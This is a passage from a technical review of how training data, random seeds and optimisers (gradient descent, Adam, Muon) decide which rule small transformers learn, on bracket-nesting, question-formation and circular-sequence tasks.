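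They also tested how well predictors based on different kinds of information rank models that were not used to fit them. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen other model, so guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that used measurements of the attention heads scored 0.85, while one that used only the depth, number of heads and weight decay scored 0.95. The attention-head measurements were more useful for combinations of depth and weight decay that were absent from the fitting data, where the first predictor scored 0.73 and the second 0.54.

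To test whether these heads cause the behaviour, Li and colleagues made the attention uniform in every head. OOD accuracy fell in models with heads that always favour violations. It rose in models with a second type of head, which favours violations only if the whole string has too many closing brackets. Both types were more common in models that follow the nesting rule, so the second type is a sign that a model follows this rule, even though these heads work against it.

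This conflict between prediction and cause appears when the heads are classified by their behaviour on the test strings. When they were classified on ordinary strings, as they were for the predictions, making their attention uniform tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. It lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so a causal test on familiar inputs can miss a mechanism that affects OOD accuracy.

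### Changing the rule by changing the data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) showed that the choice of training strings can steer models towards either rule, even if the two rules agree on the label of every one of them. They selected the strings using the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the tolerated excess loss falls. Halving the tolerated excess loss divides the volume by about 2^λ.

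In Bayesian theory, if two solutions have the same loss and their coefficients differ by Δ, then after n examples the odds favour the one with the lower coefficient by roughly n^Δ to 1. Like the volume hypothesis, this applies to gradient training only if training tends to find the solutions that take up the most volume.

Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change the coefficients of nesting models and equal-count models. Two kinds of string stood out, both of which are rejected by both rules. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like (()))). "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their running total is below zero for at least as long as it is above, as in ))().

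They then trained 100 new models on each of three data sets.

| Training data | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original strings | 31.0% |
| 37% of the rejected strings replaced with almost nested ones | 0.4% |
| About two-thirds of the rejected strings replaced with almost equal ones | 49.7% |

With the almost nested strings, all 100 models learned the equal-count rule. The almost equal strings had a weaker effect, which Wang and Murfet attribute to how common such strings already were. About 3.7% of random strings are almost equal, but only about 0.5% are almost nested.

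The experiment is strong evidence that ambiguous data can steer the choice of rule, but the evidence for the theory behind it is mixed. As predicted, the almost nested strings raised the coefficient of nesting models and hardly affected that of equal-count models. The theory also predicted that the almost equal strings would raise the coefficient of equal-count models, but they lowered the coefficients of all models, with the largest drop in nesting models. This still favoured the nesting rule, but not for the predicted reason.

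The same approach worked on a small language model with two attention layers. When Wang and Murfet gave zero weight to tokens that mostly continue repeated phrases, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Quadrupling these tokens' normal weight made the heads form earlier.

### Question formation

A task from linguistics involves a similar choice between two rules. To turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, English moves an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

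Both rules move "does" in "My dog does chase the cats that do run". They differ on "My dog that doesn't bark does bite". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my dog that bark does bite?", and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my dog that doesn't bark bite?"

Children consistently use the hierarchical rule, and linguists disagree about whether children hear enough sentences of the second kind to learn it from experience. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, summarise earlier experiments in which standard neural networks learned this rule from ambiguous data only under special conditions, such as access to the grammatical structure of each sentence, pretraining on large amounts of text, or training long after accuracy on familiar sentences had stopped improving.

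DuSell and Cotterell instead changed the architecture by adding a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which helps track unfinished clauses. One of their models produced the entire question correctly in 32% of test cases on average, whereas models in earlier work typically scored 0%.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the choice of rule also depends on what the model has to predict. Half of their 100,000 training examples turned statements into questions, and both rules fitted all of these. In the other half, the model only had to copy statements, including ones like "My dog that doesn't bark does bite".

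Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives. In language modelling, the model predicts every word of the statement and the question. Under the other four objectives, it predicts only part of the text, such as the question or the auxiliary that moves. Models trained on each of the five objectives were nearly perfect on familiar types of sentence. On unfamiliar types, language modelling averaged about 75% over five seeds. No other objective averaged more than 60%, even after the researchers varied the size and shape of the models. The 60% average came from five 12-layer models trained to predict only the question, three of which had perfect scores.

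Ahuja and colleagues argue that a hierarchical grammar can be the simplest description of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is the simplest description of which verb moves. They tested this on verb agreement, using a Bayesian measure that scores grammars on their simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar scored better, and failed to learn it in a case where that grammar did not.

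This is only a correlation, but it may explain why predicting more of the text helps. It is not evidence of implicit bias in the strict sense, because the objectives have different losses. Representing clauses helps a model predict the words of the statement, but may not help it predict the question alone.

A single model can contain subnetworks that follow different rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a model that had an OOD accuracy of 30% after 15,000 training steps and removed some of its attention heads, leaving the other weights unchanged. This raised its OOD accuracy to 100%. Removing a different set of heads from the original model lowered it to 0%, though the network still handled sentences like those in training perfectly. They could extract both kinds of network throughout most of training. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they no longer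 found a network that followed the linear rule.

The heads to remove were chosen using sentences of the unfamiliar type, so the result shows that parts of the model are sufficient for each rule, but not how the full model combines them.

### Nested sentences and unstable runs

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the copied statements, in which no verb moves, largely determine which rule models use to move the verb in questions. The effect depends on centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as "that doesn't bark" does in "My dog that doesn't bark does bite". None of 50 models learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements had no centre embedding, but models strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement had it.

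Replacing even 1% of the centre-embedded statements with simpler ones made models considerably less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. When only 1% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, models consistently learned the linear rule. When none were, models followed neither rule, and their OOD accuracy was about 25%, as expected from random guessing among the four auxiliaries.

Evidence from an earlier stage of training seems to have less influence. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) first trained models on text with or without sentences that reveal the hierarchical rule for verb agreement, then on ambiguous English text. When the first stage was also in English, including these sentences raised accuracy on the main test from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. When the first stage was in German, Russian or Japanese, the gain was 0.5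 to 1.7 points.

In many of the runs by Qin and colleagues, the model never settled on a rule. Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were stable, but OOD accuracy kept rising and falling. The researchers measured this by testing each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes between tests. For example, successive scores of 0%, 80%, 20% and 90% give an average change of 70 percentage points.

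Mixing centre-embedded and simpler statements made such swings more common. In these mixtures, the runs that did settle ended at either 0% or 100%. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the two rules. This is plausible because both rules give the right answer on every training question, so switching between them does not raise the loss on the questions.

The variety of sentence structures also affected stability. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded statements, training was stable, but models applied the hierarchical rule only to sentences similar to those they had copied. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, so moderate variety can make the outcome less predictable than very little variety. With at least 50, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

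Li and colleagues also tried to predict which rule each of 79 question-formation models would follow. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. The predictor was whether a model had a head that attends to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did the same, so checking for the head is only modestly better than guessing. Flattening the attention in these heads had almost no effect on out-of-distribution accuracy.

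### Averages and sudden emergence

If some runs score 0% and others 100%, their average may not describe any of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 question-formation models for each setting. In one setting, 90% of the sentences meant to influence the choice of rule favoured the hierarchical rule. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

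An average of 70% could mean that every model applies the rules inconsistently, or that seven models in ten follow the hierarchical rule perfectly and the other three follow the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues report an average of about 75% for language modelling, but their results also varied between seeds, some of which reached 100%.

Zhao and colleagues argue that variation between random seeds can also explain some claims of emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as models get larger. They trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As model size increased, accuracy jumped suddenly for some seeds and improved fairly smoothly for others.

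Suppose a successful run scores 100% and a failed one 0%, and the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% between one model size and the next. The mean rises by 20 points, but the median jumps from 0% to 100%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing a jump from failure to success and a 16% chance of seeing the reverse. In the addition experiment, the most common score also jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

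Successful runs appeared abruptly, even across many seeds. They first occurred when models reached three layers, or two heads per layer, and formed a separate cluster from the start. These sizes were smaller than those at which the most common score jumped. An ability may therefore require a minimum model size, but a single run at each size is a poor way to find that minimum.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured a continuous loss instead of an all-or-nothing score, which gives no credit for partial progress. Some sceptics attribute sudden emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, but that cannot be the whole explanation here.

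Similar clusters appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. In each of 80 runs, the researchers reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training on text that included multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some models learned to answer in the required format and others did not. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time. This is only indirect evidence about large models trained from scratch, because most of the weights were the same at the start of every run.

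### Near-perfect accuracy at a single depth

A model can fail completely outside its training range even if no one has designed a second rule for it to learn. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained transformers with about a million parameters on nested brackets of four types. The models had to list the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair.

Models trained only on strings of 32 pairs with a depth of 16 were right on 99.8% of new strings of the same kind. Their accuracy fell to 34.9% when only the number of pairs changed, and to 0.0% when only the depth changed. Across all six experiments, which included longer strings and a second task, accuracy was at least 98.4% within the training range and at most 0.2% when only the nesting structure changed.

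A simple shortcut could account for this failure. If every training string has a depth of 16, every correct answer contains exactly 16 brackets. A model that always lists 16 brackets can be right on all the training data, but it will be wrong at any other depth.

Training on several depths removes this shortcut, and it helped a great deal. When Valle and Reid held out only a middle range of depths, accuracy on that range was 80.5%, or 98.0% when the models also learned to write out intermediate steps. Generalising beyond the training range was harder. When they held out the greatest depths, accuracy was 50.9% without intermediate steps and 66.7% with them.

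These figures are averages over ten seeds. Valle and Reid report that models sometimes either failed completely or succeeded perfectly, depending on the starting weights and the training sample, so individual runs may again differ greatly from the averages.

### More than one outcome from the same data

A theorem that gives a single limit for a given data set and architecture cannot fully explain these experiments, because changing only the seed can change the rule the trained model follows. Convergence in direction can be extremely slow, so runs that follow different rules when training ends might still reach the same limit if trained for longer. In that case, the limit would not describe how the trained models behave.

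Some theorems about attention allow several outcomes. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that training can converge to locally optimal tokens, and in the model Varre and colleagues studied, the starting values determine which position receives all the attention. To explain the experiments, a theory would also have to give the probability that random starting values lead to each rule.

The local learning coefficient is a step in this direction, but the simple formula for the odds predicts mixed results only when the two rules have nearly equal coefficients. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 between the coefficients gives odds of about 200,000 to 1. For the odds to be closer than 10 to 1, the coefficients must differ by less than about 0.2. Either the coefficients of the two bracket rules happen to be that close, or the formula leaves out important terms, or gradient training does not select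 solutions in proportion to their Bayesian probability. The last is a serious possibility, because random guessing and gradient training give different results in image classifiers.

Runs that never settle on one rule are even harder to reconcile with a theory about the limit of training, because the rule they follow depends on when training stops. For question formation, an adequate theory would have to predict how many runs settle and what share of those learn each rule, and explain why changing 1% of the copied statements can alter both numbers.

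## How the choice of optimiser changes the solution

Most of the theorems so far concern plain gradient descent, but developers usually train transformers with Adam. Some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V4, use a newer optimiser called Muon. All three start from the same gradient but turn it into different steps, so they can reach different solutions from the same data and starting weights.

### One gradient, three steps

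Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and scales the weight's update by the first divided by the square root of the second. Weights with large and small gradients therefore move by similar amounts. Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the gradients, so theorists often study sign descent instead, which moves every weight by the same amount.

For each weight matrix, Muon takes a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all the average's nonzero singular values to 1, or close to 1 in practice, without changing the singular vectors.

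Suppose the gradient is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], which has singular value 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The table shows the three steps, leaving out the step size and the minus sign.

| Method | Step | Strong component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 3 | 1 |
| Sign descent | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |

Sign descent loses the weak component here, but this depends on the coordinates. If we rotate them so that the gradient becomes [[3, 0], [0, 1]], the sign step is the same as Muon's.

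The optimiser already matters at the first step on the sorted lists. Plain gradient descent gave 88% of the attention to the 5 in the list 9, 2, 5, because the entries for places moved further than those for digits. A sign step moves every entry by the same amount, raising those for the digits 6 to 9 and for the last place by 1 and lowering all the others by 1. The 9 and the 5 then tie, with 47% of the attention each. Muon would still favour the 5, because W has a single column in this example and so only one singular value to rescale.

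### The margin each optimiser maximises

In a linear classifier, gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights, while Adam, under suitable conditions, maximises it relative to the largest absolute weight. Suppose the only training input is (1, 2), in the positive class, and the weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2), while sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves them along (1, 1). The new input (3, −2) scores −1 with the first direction and 1 with the second, so the two classifiers assign it to different classes.

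Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended such results to nonlinear networks with two classes. Like most earlier results for nonlinear networks, theirs requires the output to scale as a fixed power of the weights. The output must also change smoothly with the weights. The limiting direction then meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, relative to a norm that depends on the optimiser:

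- for gradient descent with momentum, the Euclidean norm of all the weights
- for Adam, the largest absolute value of any weight
- for Muon, the largest singular value of any weight matrix

The theorem also assumes that the steps are infinitely small, the learning rate decays suitably, and the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin. When Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, the margins differed between optimisers as predicted.

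The result for Adam leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If this constant is 10⁻⁸ and two weights have gradients of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, Adam moves both by nearly the same amount. If the gradients shrink to 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹², the constant dominates the denominator, and the first weight moves about 99 times as far as the second, much as in gradient descent. An earlier theorem that keeps the constant therefore arrives at the Euclidean margin. Gronich and Vardi argue that leaving the constant out is more realistic, because gradients in practice rarely become that small. They also cite a 2025 result that training on batches of examples can change Adam's bias even in linear models.

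Softmax attention does not meet the scaling assumption. In the two-by-two margin example, scaling the head and W together from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.41, and scaling them from 2 to 4 multiplies it by 2.23, so the output does not grow as a fixed power of the scale. A linear attention layer without residual connections meets the assumption, but practical transformers do not.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, proved a separate result for one softmax attention layer. Muon first trains the output-value matrix on single-token contexts, which teaches the model which answer each token stands for. It then trains the key-query matrix W on full contexts with the output-value matrix fixed. The result requires the token vectors to be orthogonal. In every context, the token that stands for the right answer must appear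 at least as often as any other token, and some W must separate the right tokens from the rest.

Under these conditions, Muon drives W towards the largest possible margin relative to its largest singular value. Adam, with its stability constant included, drives W towards the largest margin relative to the Frobenius norm, as gradient descent does. The upper bound on the distance from the best margin shrinks roughly as log t/√t after t steps for Muon, much faster than the 1/log t bound for Adam. In experiments with 64 tokens, each optimiser came closer to its own predicted margin than the other optimiser did.

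Muon's margin can constrain the response to new queries less tightly. In the two-by-two example, the second column of the matrix determines the scores for the query (0, 1), and the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm has zeros in that column. Replacing both zeros with ½ leaves the largest singular value unchanged, so Muon's criterion does not distinguish between the two matrices.

Wu and colleagues also give a guarantee for unseen contexts. If, for the same query, token A outscores B in one training context and B outscores C in another, then A outscores C in a new context, even if A and C never occurred together in training. This is generalisation to new combinations, but it is not an advantage of Muon. It follows from adding score differences, so any optimiser that separates the tokens in training would achieve it.

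### Adam and weaker features

Margin theorems describe the end of training but not which features of the data a network uses. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues studied this in a two-layer ReLU network. In their data, one class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent, but a straight vertical line separates most of the points.

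A proof shows that gradient flow learns a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal coordinate, while sign descent learns a bent boundary that uses both coordinates. Sign descent uses the vertical coordinate despite its smaller gradient because it ignores gradient size. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss and a fixed output layer. With finite data and cross-entropy, Adam still learned a bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

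The difference was much larger under some distribution shifts. In one experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which every 0 had a red patch and every 1 or 2 had a green patch, so both the digit and the colour identified the class. When they swapped the colours in the test images, a network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the images correctly, and one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly.

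Each image in a harder task combined a picture of a car or truck, which always determined the label, with a handwritten digit that matched the label in 95% of training images. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group when test images are grouped by label and by whether the digit matches it.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
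| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Both networks relied on the digit, since even Adam's 14.2% is far below chance, but the last row suggests that Adam's network had learned more about the vehicles. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam did better on the worst group in four standard benchmarks, two with images and two with text. They do not conclude that Adam is always preferable, and note that a bias towards simple solutions can help on data like the training data.

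Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a case where SGD does better than Adam or Muon. They added a single bright pixel to each handwritten digit, with a different position for each of the ten classes. At normal brightness, SGD reached the highest peak accuracy of the three on digits without the pixel. When the pixel and the digit indicated different classes, the fully trained SGD network mostly classified by the digit, while the Muon network mostly classified by the pixel. Making the pixel brighter eventually reversed the ranking in peak accuracy.

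Their explanation is that SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. This fits both sets of results. However, peak accuracy is a generous measure because a developer would need test images without the shortcut to know when to stop training.

### How Muon learns components together

Dragutinović and colleagues base this explanation on a two-layer linear network. Under gradient flow from very small weights, a component with strength s in the data grows according to

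dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ),

where σ is its current size in the model. Strong components grow first, which is the stagewise growth in rank described earlier. With Muon, in an idealised form, σ is the smaller of t² and s. All components grow at the same rate and the weak ones finish first.

Suppose the data have two components with strengths 4 and 1, and the model's learned strength for each starts at one millionth. Under gradient flow, when the strong component has reached 99% of its final size, the weak one has reached 0.014%. With Muon, the weak component reaches its final size when the strong one is at 25%.

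A similar result has been proved for linear attention with several heads, trained on regression problems given in the prompt. Gradient flow learns the heads one after another, while Muon learns them all at once. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed only two, gradient descent used two and Muon used all 20.

The first test of whether this affects generalisation used a linear network with seven input sources and seven outputs. Each source encodes the same four items differently, and every output should give the same four answers. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs. The network can learn one shared mapping, which works for all 49 pairs, or handle each trained pair separately.

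SGD learned the mapping shared by all the combinations. A simplified version of Muon without momentum fitted the 14 trained combinations equally well but failed on the untrained ones. Every trained combination contributes to the shared mapping's gradient, which makes that gradient larger, so the mapping grows faster under SGD. Muon removes this advantage by equalising the singular values of the gradient.

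### The unseen skip

The main transformer experiment uses sequences that go round a circle of eight numbers. With a skip of 2, a sequence might run 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, 3, and with a skip of −1 it goes backwards one number at a time. The model must predict the next number. It has two softmax attention layers with two heads each and no feedforward layers.

Eight equal steps always lead back to the same number, so after the first eight numbers the model can handle any skip by copying the number from eight places earlier. A model that learns each skip separately has no rule for a new skip.

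Dragutinović and colleagues trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on −2. The model trained with SGD generalised to the new skip, but the one trained with Muon did not. The result was the same when they trained on 1, 2, 3, −2 and −3 and tested on −1, and when they used three or four heads per layer.

They suggest that Muon activates all the heads at once, so different heads end up learning related skips. But Muon also failed with a single head per layer, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Weight decay, which had mixed effects in the bracket task, did not help here, nor did introducing the skips gradually.

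Adam and AdamW also failed. AdamW did better when the weights started training one group at a time, in imitation of SGD's stages, although the improvement depended heavily on the learning rate. This is some evidence that the order of learning matters.

SGD's success disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or feedforward layers, or reduced the rank of the heads. The experiment is good evidence that the optimiser can determine whether a transformer extends a pattern. But ordinary language models use cross-entropy, normalisation and feedforward layers, so the result gives little reason to expect that SGD would make them generalise better.

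### Noise from small batches

The theory for Muon assumes that each step uses all the training data, but *From Parallel to Sequential* argues that the noise in small batches restores a preference for strong components.

If each step uses only the sign of a single gradient, strong noise makes the average step proportional to the gradient. Suppose the true gradients of two components are 0.2 and 0.1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each. Without noise, both components would move by 1. With noise, the sign is right only slightly more often than wrong, so the steps mostly cancel out, and the components move by 0.16 and 0.08 on average. The paper proves that this proportionality can hold even for noise with infinite variance.

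The effect on the order of learning is weaker than in gradient descent. For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, the average growth follows dσ/dt = √σ(s − σ) in rescaled time. The table applies this equation to the two components with strengths 4 and 1.

| Training method | Weak component when the strong one is at 50% | Weak component when the strong one is at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.004% | 0.014% |
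| Muon without noise | 100% | 100% |
| Muon with strong noise | 17% | 82% |

In simulations with real batches, the delays were larger than this formula predicts, possibly because it leaves out the low-rank structure of batch noise. The theory also predicts a clearer order in deeper networks.

Even with noise, Muon may not reach the same solution as gradient descent. In a model where each weight is a product of two trained numbers, Muon reduces to sign descent. With noise and very small starting values, it minimises the sum of |wᵢ|^1.5. For the earlier training example with input (1, 2) and label 5, this gives the weights (0.56, 2.22), whereas gradient descent from similarly small starting values approaches (0, 2.5). For the input (2, −1), the Muon solution predicts −1.11 and the gradient descent solution predicts −2.5.

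The evidence from larger models is mixed. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches led to weights with a lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix uses. The effective rank of the key-query product was about 42% higher with the largest batches than with the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.3% to 0.6%.

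A lower rank does not show that a model has found a shared rule. In the experiment with seven sources, the simplified Muon used batches of just 14 random examples, one for each trained combination, and still failed to generalise. Batch noise may explain why Muon keeps some bias towards simple solutions, but it does not change the earlier results on shared structure.

### Rare patterns and shared structure

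Learning weak components early is useful when they represent rare but correct patterns. In the linear network, a component 100 times weaker than another takes roughly 100 times as long to learn under gradient flow, but idealised Muon finishes learning the weaker one first. Dragutinović and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 in which Muon learned common and rare patterns more evenly than other optimisers. In one, transformers memorised biographical facts that appeared with different frequencies, and Muon did better than Adam.

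Shared structure poses the opposite problem. A general rule is strong because many examples contribute to it, and an optimiser that learns every component at the same speed is less likely to learn that rule before it fits the examples separately. Real training data contain rare facts, shared rules, and shortcuts that may be strong or weak, so a general ranking of optimisers by how well they generalise would be misleading. To predict which optimiser will do better on a particular distribution shift, we would need to know how strong the intended rule is in the training data compared with the alternatives, and no one can yet measure this reliably in language models.
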